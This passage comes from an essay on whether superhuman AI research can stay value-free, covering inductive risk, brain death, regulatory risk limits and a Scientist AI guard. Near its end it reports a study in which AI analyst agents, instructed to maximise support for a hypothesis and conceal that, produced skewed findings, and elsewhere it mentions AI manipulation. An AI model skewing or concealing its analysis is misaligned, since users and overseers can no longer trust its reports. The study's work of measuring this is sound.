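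A claim becomes less useful as it becomes more cautious. Knowing only that nerve damage is a possible outcome is not enough to choose a dose, even though nobody will dispute it. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), concludes for practical reasons of this kind that scientists who advise policy makers have to make value judgments. Deciding how cautious to make a claim also means weighing neutrality against usefulness, and the evidence does not settle how much of one to give up for the other.

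Menon and Stegenga grant that completely value-free science may be neither possible nor desirable, but think scientists should still work towards it. They look for "bifurcation points", where two sets of values that people actually hold lead to incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. The cancer drug is at a bifurcation point when p = 0.95. More evidence could remove the disagreement if it raised p to 0.995, because even someone who sets the threshold at 0.99 would then accept the drug. But gathering more evidence takes time and money, and sometimes requires exposing more people to the drug.

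Schurz thinks that a bare probability means little to most people, and he wants scientists to give conditional advice as well. Scientists would work out what follows if someone holds certain values, and the people they advise would decide whether they hold those values. His main example is the Italian town of L'Aquila, where an earthquake killed more than 300 people in April 2009. Three years later, a court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to prison for giving the all-clear. The experts said they had only described the recent tremors as within the normal range. A revised judgment in 2014 cleared them but not the official.

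Schurz would have had the experts say something different. If the probability of a serious earthquake is 5 per cent, people should leave if they think that staying through one would be more than 20 times as bad as leaving home for a while. Even a rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent might persuade a mother to leave with her children, though not a farmer with livestock to look after. For the cancer drug at p = 0.95, the equivalent advice is to accept the dose only if a false claim of safety is at most 19 times as bad as a missed safe drug. (The two figures agree, because people who stay through an earthquake have at least saved the cost of leaving.)

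He also compares two statements on the Covid-19 pandemic by the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. In December 2020, it called a hard lockdown absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view, without weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. A year later, it presented two options: a lockdown for everyone, or restrictions on contact for unvaccinated people only. A citizen could then accept the academy's science but disagree with the option it preferred.

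According to Schurz, the experts at L'Aquila did what Rudner and Douglas recommend when they made the decision for people. This is unfair to Rudner, who wanted scientists to be precise about their value judgments and warned against making them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". Rudner and Schurz both favour openness, but they disagree about whether making value judgments is part of the scientist's job.

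Conditional advice suits superhuman work better than any other version of the separation view. A patient can say how much worse one mistake would be than another without understanding the chemistry. But the patient still has to rely on the figure of 0.95, and the system may have made value judgments while producing it.

### Judgments inside the evidence

In the 1930s and 1940s, philosophers tried to reserve the justification of scientific claims for reason and evidence alone, but Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that values could not be completely excluded even there. In her best-known case, pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from rats given dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and disagreed about what some slides showed. Someone who mainly fears overlooking a danger has a reason to count a doubtful slide as cancer, while someone who mainly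 fears needless regulation has a reason not to. The pathologists cannot leave this decision to the regulator, because they have to classify the slides before anyone can calculate a probability.

Douglas does not want values to replace evidence. Menon and Stegenga explain that she distinguishes a direct role for values, in which they change how probable a hypothesis seems, from an indirect role, in which they help set how much certainty is enough. Values would play a direct role if an AI system believed the drug was 95 per cent likely to be safe but reported 90 per cent out of concern for patients. The patients would then be worse informed, and those who were already cautious would count the same danger twice.

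Schurz has two replies to the problem of the slides. His first is that the risks of error at each step combine, by the laws of probability, into an overall risk for the final hypothesis, and decision-makers only need to know that overall risk. If scientists cannot estimate a risk, they should say so. His second reply is that scientists should mark the doubtful slides and leave them out of the calculation.

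Researchers who leave out doubtful cases are still making a choice that affects the result. Suppose 100 rats receive a substance, and 20 have clear tumours, 10 are doubtful and 70 are healthy. Among 100 untreated rats, 15 have clear tumours, 2 are doubtful and 83 are healthy. If the doubtful rats count as having tumours, the substance appears to raise the tumour rate by 13 percentage points. If they count as healthy, it appears to raise the rate by 5 points. If the researchers leave them out, the increase appears to be about 7 points, which is close to the more reassuring estimate.

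It would be better to report all three figures, or to give each doubtful slide a probability of showing a tumour and carry that probability through to the final result. That would follow Schurz's other suggestion, and an AI system could do it far more thoroughly than a team of pathologists. It would still have to make some assumptions, since a real project contains too many small thresholds to treat them all this way.

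Dressel asks how far a perfect reasoner could avoid relying on non-epistemic values. He imagines a scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and cares most about the advancement of science. This scientist forms degrees of belief and maximises expected value, using a parameter, T, that sets the weight of a decision's scientific benefits relative to its other benefits. At T = 1, only the scientific benefits count. Dressel finds nothing that forces the scientist to choose a lower value of T, so he thinks Rudner's argument fails to show that non-epistemic values must play a role. He does think they should play a role when two options are equally good for science, because considering the public then does science no harm, and choosing at random would forgo a possible benefit. Such ties may be fairly common, especially in young fields and where the evidence supports only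 a range of probabilities.

His scientist can avoid non-epistemic values only because he defines that scientist as putting science first. An AI system developing a drug for patients has a different purpose, and setting T at 1 would mean ignoring the people it is supposed to help. Superhuman research will also often resemble research in a young field, with wide ranges of probability and many near-ties. So the argument answers Rudner in the case of the ideal scientist, but it gives little reason to think the cancer project can avoid non-epistemic values.

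Dressel also considers ways for the public to settle the values in advance. Citizen panels can have real influence, but they are slow, expensive and poorly suited to the many technical decisions in a single study. General guidelines are more practical, but whoever applies them to each decision still has to judge which errors matter more. Scientists could instead make the judgments themselves and disclose them. Readers could then ignore a study if they rejected its value judgments, but they could seldom work out what the results would have been with a different model.

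AI could help with that last problem. After finishing an analysis, a system can often repeat it with another model, or with the doubtful slides classified differently, and show which choices change the conclusion. Few human teams have the resources to do this for every study. However, the system can vary only the choices that it or its users have recognised as choices.

### The Robot Scientist

Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non‑epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, argue that the Robot Scientist tested hypotheses without any moral, social or economic values. If they are right, it is better evidence for the separation view than an imaginary scientist. Ross King and colleagues presented the machine in 2004 in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*. It could propose hypotheses, design and carry out experiments, and interpret the results.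 Sikorski and Liu argue that only epistemic values play a part in how such systems construct and test hypotheses.

Sikorski and Liu also criticise Ravit Dotan's argument for the opposite conclusion. Dotan relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorems of machine learning, according to which no learning algorithm is best for every problem, and infers that epistemic values are not enough to choose between hypotheses. Sikorski and Liu reply that the theorems do not imply that all hypotheses have the same average expected error.

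King's robot had to find out which gene was responsible for each step yeast takes to make certain amino acids. It worked with strains of yeast that each lacked one gene. A strain that cannot complete a step will grow only if its food supplies what it cannot make, so the foods it grows on show where the missing step is. The program began with hypotheses that fitted what it knew. It then repeatedly chose an experiment, measured the growth of the yeast and discarded any hypothesis that the result contradicted.

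The program chose experiments based on both their price and what their results might reveal. For each candidate, it estimated the cost of the experiments it would still need if the yeast grew and if it did not, weighted each estimate by the probability of that outcome, and added the candidate's own price. It then picked the candidate with the lowest expected total. King and colleagues reported that this strategy cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and that it was competitive with human performance.

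The robot as a whole was not free of non-epistemic values, because price is a non-epistemic concern. This does not refute Sikorski and Liu, whose claim is about constructing and testing hypotheses. The price of the yeast's food helped determine which experiment came next, but it did not affect which hypotheses the robot eliminated once the yeast had grown or failed to grow. With unlimited money, the robot could have run the same experiments in any order and eliminated the same hypotheses.

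Real projects run out of money, and then the order of the tests matters. Suppose the cancer system uses the same rule and can choose between cheap tests on cells and a two-year animal study of nerve damage that costs a thousand times as much. It may well put off the animal study for as long as cheap tests still eliminate some hypotheses. If the budget runs out first, the system will have nothing to report about nerve damage, the harm that costs most to detect, even though it drew every conclusion correctly. Price can therefore influence the conclusions a system reaches by the end of a project even if it never affects how the system assesses a result.

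The yeast experiments were also a weak test of Rudner's argument about thresholds. The robot needed a cut-off to decide whether a culture had grown, but a mistake in either direction would have wasted a few experiments and harmed nobody. The Robot Scientist may show that a machine can test hypotheses by epistemic values alone when little depends on the answer, but it does not show that a machine could do so in toxicology, where one kind of error can injure people.

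### An AI that estimates the probability of harm

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would keep much closer to Jeffrey's division of labour. It would have no goals of its own and would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. Both would allow for uncertainty, so the answers would be probabilities based on many possible theories, not just the most likely one.

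The Scientist AI would also guard other AI systems. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set threshold. In the cancer project, an ordinary agent might propose a dose for the first human trial, and the trial could go ahead only if the estimated probability of harm was low enough. A system without goals should also have no reason to skew its estimates. This is an advantage, because skewed estimates can steer a decision without anyone seeing a value judgment.

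Somebody still has to set the threshold. By the formula for accepting a hypothesis, it depends on how much worse it is to allow a harmful action than to block a harmless one. If it is 99 times as bad, the guard should block anything with more than a 1 per cent probability of harm. If it is 9 times as bad, the limit is 10 per cent. The guard would block a dose with a 5 per cent probability of causing lasting nerve damage at the 1 per cent limit but allow it at the 10 per cent limit, although the Scientist AI's estimate is the same in both cases.

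Defining harm is harder still. Many cancer drugs cause nausea and hair loss. If these count as harm, its probability is close to 1 for almost any useful dose, and the guard will block nearly every trial. If they do not, someone has to draw a line between hair loss and nerve damage, and perhaps another between numb fingertips and being unable to walk. A single limit for all harms would not work, because a 1 per cent chance of a rash is much less serious than a 1 per cent chance of death. People would have to list the harms and set a limit for each, with different limits for dying patients and healthy carriers. They would also have to decide whether to count deaths that occur because the guard held back a good drug.

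The developers could leave the definition to the Scientist AI and ask it to predict what people would count as harm. This may be sensible for rashes and numb fingertips, since people have written plenty about both. But it would no longer keep value judgments separate from the technical work, because the system would rely on what it had learned about human values, as the only-new-knowledge view recommends. The system would have to do this whenever a compound had an effect that nobody had thought to put on the list.

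## The view that new understanding raises new value questions

People can list an effect as a harm only if they have some idea of what they think about it. Defenders of the only-new-knowledge view can allow for unlisted effects, because a system that has learned human values can work out what people would say about them. On the new-questions view, people would sometimes say nothing definite, or say different things depending on how the question is worded, so even a perfect model of them would not contain an answer.

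The modest version of this view is that existing values leave some questions open, so people have to decide them. The ambitious version is that people would need values they have never had. Even the modest version is a problem for the only-new-knowledge view, because an AI system cannot copy a judgment that nobody has made and that existing values do not settle.

### Goals stated in concepts that science replaces

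People state goals using concepts that research can change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) defines an agent's ontology as its model of what exists in its environment. He says an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces the model its programmers used to define its goal. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention atoms at all.

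De Blanc proposed a way to translate the goal and tried it on a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Let U(s) be the value of old square s, and let φ(s | t) be the probability that new square t corresponds to old square s. The value of the new square is then the average

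V(t) = Σ φ(s | t) × U(s), summed over the old squares.

How a goal translates into the new model depends on φ. De Blanc chose φ, and a second map in the other direction, so that each model could stand in for the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts a step there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would from the new model directly. A computer search found several candidate maps. The best one matched the new model's ends to the old model's ends and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The table applies that map to de Blanc's goal and to a second goal, which is to stand in the left half.

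| Goal | Value of old squares 1 to 4 | Value of new squares 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Stand in the left half | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |

The translation preserves De Blanc's goal. Under the other goal, it gives the middle square half the value of the squares to its left, although nothing about the corridor makes that square half as good. Whether the middle square should count depends on why anyone wanted the agent on the left. If the reason was that the left half had a roof, the agent should check whether the roof covers the middle square. De Blanc's method can't use that reason because it compares only the two models' predictions. He calls the method ad hoc and hopes others will find a better one.

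Today's language models learn about temperature from people, who adopted quantum physics without changing their minds about heating. Developers don't define the models' goals by hand in terms of atoms. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) criticizes the standard examples because it is moderately obvious how humans would want to resolve the crisis in each.

The cancer project could produce a crisis of this easy kind. Suppose the company wants a drug that kills cancer cells and spares healthy ones, and the system discovers thousands of cell states with no sharp line between cancerous and healthy. People fear cancer because it kills, so the system can rank the states by how likely they are to become fatal. It still has to decide how much risk is too much, but people already make such decisions. A concept can break down without raising a new value question if people's reason for using it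 still applies.

Some alignment researchers suspect a deeper problem than translation. Someone who needs a large body of new understanding can learn it or leave it in a separate system. Regulators who learned the new biology would think in its concepts, and might come to want different things. If they left it to the AI system, they would depend on advice they could not check for neutrality. The argument isn't conclusive, since people learn a great deal without changing what they want. Depending on advice that can't be checked is also a problem of oversight, which would exist even if every value question had a familiar answer.

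### Frozen brains, copied minds and simulated patients

Suppose programmers teach an AI system the category "person" from examples, none of which is a cryonically suspended brain (one preserved at a very low temperature in the hope of reviving its owner). By most physical measures, such a brain is more like a rock than like a living human, so a system that generalizes by similarity will probably class it as an object, perhaps with great confidence. Someone who wants to avoid killing people would presume that it is a person until they knew otherwise, because of the chance of revival, which played no part in the training examples.

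This shows how badly a few examples can teach a category, but it is weak evidence that existing human values can't answer new questions. The idea that one should not destroy somebody who could live again is old, and the doubt is mostly about whether revival will ever work. A language model's training data also includes what people think about cryonics.

Copying minds is a harder case. Democracies give each person one vote, and because people can't be copied, nobody has had to say whether the vote belongs to a body, a mind or a separate life. If someone could make a thousand working copies of their own mind, and each copy got a vote, the rich could win elections by copying themselves. If the copies had to share one vote, each would have only a thousandth of a vote, despite having its own thoughts and plans. The principle of one person, one vote does not settle which rule is right.

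The cancer project could run into a similar problem. Tests for nerve damage are slow and expensive, so the system might try the drug on a simulated human brain. It would first have to decide whether the simulation was good enough. It couldn't require an exact match, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, meaning that tiny differences soon grow into large ones. The simulation would instead have to match the brain in the ways that matter, and people care much more about some differences, such as epilepsy or psychosis, than about others. Deciding which differences matter is a value judgment, but a model trained on human text could probably make it sensibly.

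The question gets harder once the simulation is adequate. The more closely it reproduces a patient's pain, the better the evidence it gives about the drug, and the more reason there is to suspect that it is in pain. Nobody knows how to find out whether it feels anything, though that may be a matter of fact. How much its pain should count against the pain of future patients is a value judgment. People have lived with animals for thousands of years and still disagree about how much animals count, and they have no experience with simulated patients.

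### Values far from ordinary life

A more radical argument is that human values may be undefined in situations far from the ones people know. An image classifier can work well on pictures like those it was trained on but give confident nonsense on very different ones. Similarly, evolution and upbringing shaped human value judgments in a fairly small range of situations, and those judgments may not make sense elsewhere. AI could create unfamiliar situations by giving people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt. Even an AI trying to please people could do this, because a search for whatever they like most may find something that exploits a quirk in their judgment, such as a more powerful version of an addictive game or a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.

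One objection is that people's values can't be mistaken by their own standard. Someone comparing two completely alien situations may be indifferent, in which case the system can pick either without harm. But people trust some of their own reactions more than others. They give more weight to a value they have held since childhood and can defend than to one they picked up yesterday from a clever advertisement. And a person who would approve of the simulated patient in the morning and object in the evening, depending on who explained it, isn't indifferent and would probably feel that they had been wrong at one of those times.

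People can also reason explicitly, which has served them well in conditions very unlike those in which they evolved. Reasoning can help them notice when a gut reaction is wrong, but it takes time and can err in the same direction as the gut reaction. The comparison with image classifiers makes it plausible that human values become unreliable in some conditions, but it doesn't show which ones.

### How doctors redefined death

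Better evidence comes from a case in which technology put people in a state nobody had been in before. *Defining Death Anew* explains that, in nature, failure of the brain inevitably stops the heart and lungs, and failure of the heart and lungs inevitably kills the brain, so nobody had to decide which failure made a person dead. People did worry about mistakes, and according to *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect*, one physician reported seven hundred premature burials in 1896. But people agreed that the mistake was burying someone who was still alive. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working.

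In 1958, the Supreme Court of Arkansas heard a case about a married couple who had been in a car accident. The husband died at the scene, and the wife lay unconscious in hospital for 17 days before she died. A petitioner offered medical evidence that both had died at the same instant because neither had regained consciousness. The court refused to consider the evidence and declared that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

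Ten years later, a committee at Harvard Medical School recommended the opposite for some of these patients. In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, Beecher, Adams and colleagues (1968) proposed that doctors pronounce patients dead if they did not respond to anything, did not move or breathe unaided, and had no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis, and doctors would repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later.

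The committee gave two reasons for wanting a new criterion. These patients were a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on people who needed the beds, and the old criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation. Neither reason was a discovery about dying. The committee acknowledged moral and religious issues but expected that no new statute would be needed, since courts already treated death as a question of fact for physicians. It also advised doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the respirator, because otherwise they would legally be turning it off on a living person.

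Doctors agreed on the tests much more readily than on what the tests showed. Time magazine reported in 1968 that consensus on the criteria was virtually worldwide, although a World Medical Association meeting in Sydney, with 212 members from 28 nations, had failed to agree on a precise definition of death.

Robert Truog, a Harvard bioethicist and intensive care physician, calls the step from declaring someone permanently unconscious to declaring them dead "more of a moral judgment than a biological fact" in the Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky* (2018). He says that relying on a moral judgment made people uncomfortable, and in 1981 a presidential commission looked for a biological basis. The neurologist James Bernat provided one, arguing that the brain integrates the whole body and that the body breaks down within days without it.

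Truog thinks Bernat was probably right about patients in 1981, but modern intensive care can keep some brain-dead patients' bodies going for years. Jahi McMath, a Californian girl, grew and went through puberty in the nearly five years after doctors declared her brain-dead. Truog concludes that brain death is not necessarily biological death. He would still draw the line at brain death, because doing so allows families to mourn and patients to donate organs, and these donations have saved or improved hundreds of thousands of lives.

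### Whether the values were new

*Hauntological dimensions of heart transplantation* quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who approved of the new definition but called it "an ethical choice masquerading as a medical fact". However, people may have made that choice by applying values they already held to new facts. Doctors had always wanted to save the sick and had never wanted to kill one patient to help another. Pope Pius XII had said in 1957 that doctors did not have to continue extraordinary treatment indefinitely in hopeless cases.

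Accounts differ on which old value most influenced the redefinition of death. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers* presents the redefinition as a way to increase the supply of organs, but reports that the researcher Wijdicks found transplantation was not its main driver. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* puts more weight on what was new. It describes brain death as a fundamentally novel category and says that moral norms, rights and duties changed along with it.

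How people respond to the facts can help distinguish these accounts. If people were only applying old values, those who had agreed about every earlier death should mostly have agreed about the new cases once they knew the facts, and should have changed their minds if the facts behind their verdict turned out to be false. If the old values left the question open, people could agree on the facts and still disagree about the cases, or keep a verdict even if its factual basis turned out to be false. Brain death fits the second pattern better. Doctors agreed on the tests without agreeing on a definition, and Truog kept the line after rejecting Bernat's biological claims. But Truog is only one doctor, and he may never have relied on those claims.

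The disagreement may also have existed all along without anyone noticing. Before the ventilator, someone who thinks that a person is essentially a mind and someone who thinks that a person is a living body would have agreed in almost every case about whether a patient had died. In 1968, each may have applied a value they already held. This is hard to rule out, but it would not help an AI system much, because a system learns from what people say and do, and that would rarely have shown the difference before ventilators.

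A language model trained only on text from before 1950 would know that doctors recognised death by the absence of breath and heartbeat, and it would have read a great deal about minds and souls departing. To classify patients on ventilators as alive or dead, it would have to work out whether people cared about the heartbeat itself or used it as a sign of something else, which they had rarely needed to say. Researchers could try something like this by training several models on old text with different methods and giving them all the same patients to classify. If the models all agreed, that would suggest that the old values already contained an answer, whereas if small changes in training changed the classifications, that would suggest that they did not.

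The available evidence suggests that nobody needed a new basic value in 1968, but existing values did not settle where to draw the line. The case therefore supports the modest version of the new-questions view but gives little support to the ambitious one.

### Whether an AI system could extend values as people do

People did settle on a definition, at least in law, and perhaps an AI system could settle new questions in the same way. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, develops this idea in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Philosophers often extend a concept to an unfamiliar case by proposing a principle, comparing it with their intuitions about particular cases, and adjusting both until they fit. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do this kind of "human-like philosophy". He expects advanced systems to be able to do it eventually, more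 or less by default, and expects it to be harder to ensure that they do it in the way people would endorse.

He concedes much to the new-questions view. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to cases such as the use of pigs in medical experiments. There may only be a way that is "ours", and we may not have a clear sense of what it is. Different people might also extend the same values differently, even after long reflection, and no experiment will show that they went wrong. A system that did human-like philosophy well could still reach a conclusion about the simulated patient that many people would accept. But it would be deciding something their values had left open, and someone would have had to choose whose way of reflecting it should follow.

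Carlsmith also gives reasons not to worry too much about borderline cases. Whatever makes a case borderline often makes it less important. Someone who values life, for instance, need not care very much whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer is alive. This doesn't always hold. A patient on a ventilator was a borderline case of a living person, but whether another patient received a heart could depend on whether the first was classified as alive.

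Carlsmith adds that most philosophical mistakes are not catastrophic, and that a system that is unsure can often just ask. Asking would make sense in the cancer project, as long as people can form an opinion without being steered. A system that asks regulators about simulated patients has to choose what to tell them first and which comparisons to offer, and if the regulators have no settled view, those choices may decide the answer. Carlsmith treats manipulation as an urgent exception to his advice to leave hard philosophical questions for later. Advanced systems will be able to manipulate people even while helping with safety research, and people may not understand all the ways these systems could do it.

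### Staying where the old concepts are clear

Another proposal would let a system use its new understanding only when an action's consequences have a clear meaning in the old concepts. The cancer system could then use biology that no person understands, as long as it could truthfully report that a compound shrinks tumours and causes mild nausea. It would set aside any compound whose effects people had no settled way to judge.

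This would avoid many of the hard cases, but it would also give up whatever good the unclear options would have done. It also assumes that the system can tell when a concept has stopped being clear. A system that confidently classed the frozen brain as an object would see no reason to hold back. Similarly, the old concept of death gave the Arkansas court a clear verdict, and the court treated the matter as settled. Ten years later, the Harvard committee recommended a criterion under which some breathing patients would count as dead.

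A defender of the only-new-knowledge view can also say that most technical work doesn't involve such cases, which is probably true. In the cancer project, choosing the target, the evidence threshold and the tolerated toxicity all require trade-offs that people already make, even if badly. Only an unusual step such as the brain simulation would raise a question that their values might not settle. This reply means the defender can no longer claim that superhuman tasks never raise new value questions, but can still claim that most don't, and that may be enough for many purposes.

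It may be impossible to tell in advance which technical tasks will raise new value questions. Doctors introduced ventilators to keep people breathing, but the machines also raised the question of whether a patient whose brain had stopped working was dead. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, by Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, proposes training a superhuman system to split complex tasks into subtasks that people can still guide, partly because human values change over time. The plan relies on the hypothesis that if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned with human values, the complete solution will be too, and the paper calls for researchers to measure whether this is so. Ventilators are a reason to doubt the hypothesis, because an inspector could have approved the pump, the tube and the alarm separately, and the question about death would still have come up when doctors connected the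 machine to such a patient.

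## Risk tolerance: how much error and danger is accepted

An inspector who approves the parts of a project one at a time can also miss their combined danger. Risk tolerance is the probability and size of harm or error that a decision-maker accepts for a given benefit. On the separation view, people should set a project's risk tolerances, but they can do this only if they can list them. Regulators have listed and quantified some of these tolerances for decades.

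### Limits that people have written down

According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), European rules for large aircraft set an upper limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour on the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition. The figure looks like a discovery about aircraft, but it comes from a division. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It then assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each one gets a hundredth of the total:

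(1 / 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

Physics does not determine how safe flying should be. If regulators had aimed for one accident per 100 million hours, the same division would have given each failure condition a limit of one per 10 billion hours. The rules also require designers to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however improbable the failure, so regulators evidently did not want to rely on probabilities alone.

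Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set its limits on risk after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE recounts that Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the inquiry recommended that it publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes the scheme that followed, in which some risks are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable.

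HSE's upper limit is usually given as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It treats risks below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE accepts ten times as much risk for a welder at the plant, who took the job and gets paid for it, as for someone who lives next door, even though radiation does the same damage to both. Aviation's objective is stricter, since someone who flew 100 hours a year in aircraft that only just met it would face about a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident due to system failure, a tenth of HSE's limit for the public. However, HSE also expects companies to do better than its limits where they reasonably can.

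Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly said that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of its igniting the atmosphere had been more than about 3 in a million. The evidence for this is weak. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, published fourteen years after the first test. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later denied that there had ever been such a chance. If Compton did use the figure, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, without counting later generations. Whether the weapon was worth that risk was a value judgment that physics could not settle.

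### Limits that nobody writes down

Most of the tolerances in a research project are never stated as limits. Suppose the AI system in the cancer project gives ten rats a high dose of the drug and scores the damage to their nerves. Untreated rats score 0. Nine of the treated rats score 2 and one scores 22. That last rat may be unusually sensitive to the drug, or it may have already been ill. One common rule discards any reading more than 2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread) from the mean, and another discards only readings more than 3 away. This rat is about 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the first rule discards it, which gives an average score of 2, and the second keeps it, which gives 4.

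The system then has to predict the damage at the dose for patients, which we can suppose is equivalent to a quarter of the rats' dose. It might assume that damage rises in proportion to the dose, or that doses below a certain threshold do no damage. As Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, explain, toxicologists faced the same choice of models when they studied dioxin. The system's two choices lead to the following predictions for patients:

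| | Damage in proportion to dose | No damage below half the rats' dose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the odd rat | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keep the odd rat | 1 | 0 |

Now suppose that regulators set the limit, as the separation view recommends, and choose 0.75. The drug exceeds it only if the system both keeps the rat and assumes proportional damage. The system's two choices therefore determine whether the drug meets the limit, even though regulators set it.

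Setting a safety margin also takes a value judgment. Researchers usually start human trials well below the highest dose that did no harm in animals, often at a tenth of it. Starting at a twentieth would protect the first volunteers better but slow the trial. An AI system must also decide when to stop checking its work, and whether another check is worthwhile depends on how bad an undiscovered mistake would be. A researcher who checks unwelcome results more thoroughly than welcome ones can reach a biased conclusion even if every check is sound.

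Some tolerances for error are set before the system starts the project. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could build a value-free machine learning program. Any finite set of data is compatible with many predictions, so a program needs further assumptions to choose between them. Johnson argues that inductive risk makes critical parts of a program's design value-laden. Her main case is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, whose designers have to weigh the harm of labeling a harmless person dangerous against the harm of missing a dangerous one.

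She considers a narrower ideal, which would keep values out only when a program updates probabilities on a fixed set of evidence. She thinks this might be defensible, but that a program limited to that task would have implausibly few uses. The drug system would need to do more, because it has to decide whether the odd rat belongs in the evidence.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the project has 200 independent steps, and the system accepts the result of each one at 99 per cent confidence. The probability that none of the 200 is wrong is

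0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

If a research project has 200 steps and an AI agent has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance that every step is right is about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is about 82 per cent. To reach 95 per cent for the whole project, the agent would need about 99.974 per cent at every step. Each step may have looked careful enough by itself, but nobody chose 13 per cent for the whole. A research agent usually picks a tolerance for each part and never works out the total. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by choosing a total first and then dividing it among the parts.

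The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but often they are not. If all 200 steps relied on the same instrument, they might be right or wrong together, and the chance that all were right could be as high as 99 per cent. Many errors are also harmless. If only ten of the steps could change the recommended dose, the chance that all ten are right is about 90 per cent, but somebody has to know which ten they are. Schurz advises scientists to combine the error risks of all steps into one overall risk, which also requires a list of the steps and some idea of which errors occur together.

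Uygun-Tunc and Tunc make an objection that would apply to the whole calculation. They argue that scientists use a statistical threshold to decide whether to accept a piece of evidence, but accept a theory only after several methods have supported it and ruled out the alternatives. In their view, scientists can judge when evidence is sufficient by the internal standards of science alone, and bringing in social values would make matters worse because evidence can't settle disagreements about those values.

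They have a point about the 13 per cent, because a later experiment can catch an earlier mistake. If the system finds no nerve damage in rats and then none in dogs, a slip in the rat study matters less. But this protection depends on the checks being independent. A second analysis that drops outliers by the same rule as the first will repeat its mistake. Independent checks also cost money. Uygun-Tunc and Tunc themselves note that the dioxin studies had too few animals to decide between the models, and that larger samples would have cost considerably more. The internal standards of science cannot determine how much to spend on reducing a danger to the public.

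### One dataset and twenty-nine teams

The rat example is invented, but there is good evidence that choices like these change real results. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave the same data to 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total. They asked each team whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered about 2,000 players and 3,000 referees, according to CMU Statistics' *Bias in soccer refereeing*.

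The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means skin tone makes no difference and 2 means dark-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables (other factors, such as a player's position, that an analyst allows for).

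Silberzahn and colleagues found little evidence that the spread came from poor or prejudiced analysts. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs about the effect, and the ratings that the teams gave each other's work did not readily explain the differences. Someone who read only one of the 29 analyses could not have known from it that another competent team would disagree.

### AI systems as analysts

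Several groups repeated this design in 2026 with AI agents in place of the teams. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used the football data and two other datasets, on AI-assisted programming and American voters. They fixed the quantity each agent had to estimate, so that agents could not disagree merely by measuring different things. They ran four language models under five instructions, which ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to an order to find as much support for it as possible. An AI auditor then read the full record of all 4,946 runs and passed 67 per cent.

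Even among these valid runs, the agents disagreed widely, and on the voter data they disagreed about the direction of the effect. The results also depended heavily on the instructions. The most extreme instruction crudely told agents to maximise the evidence and not to mention this in their reports. Agents given this instruction found support for the hypothesis more often than the sceptical agents did, by 34 percentage points on the voter data and 66 on the programming data. The auditor rejected many of the worst runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Agents that merely expected the hypothesis to be true or false differed much less, which suggests that an honest user has less to worry about.

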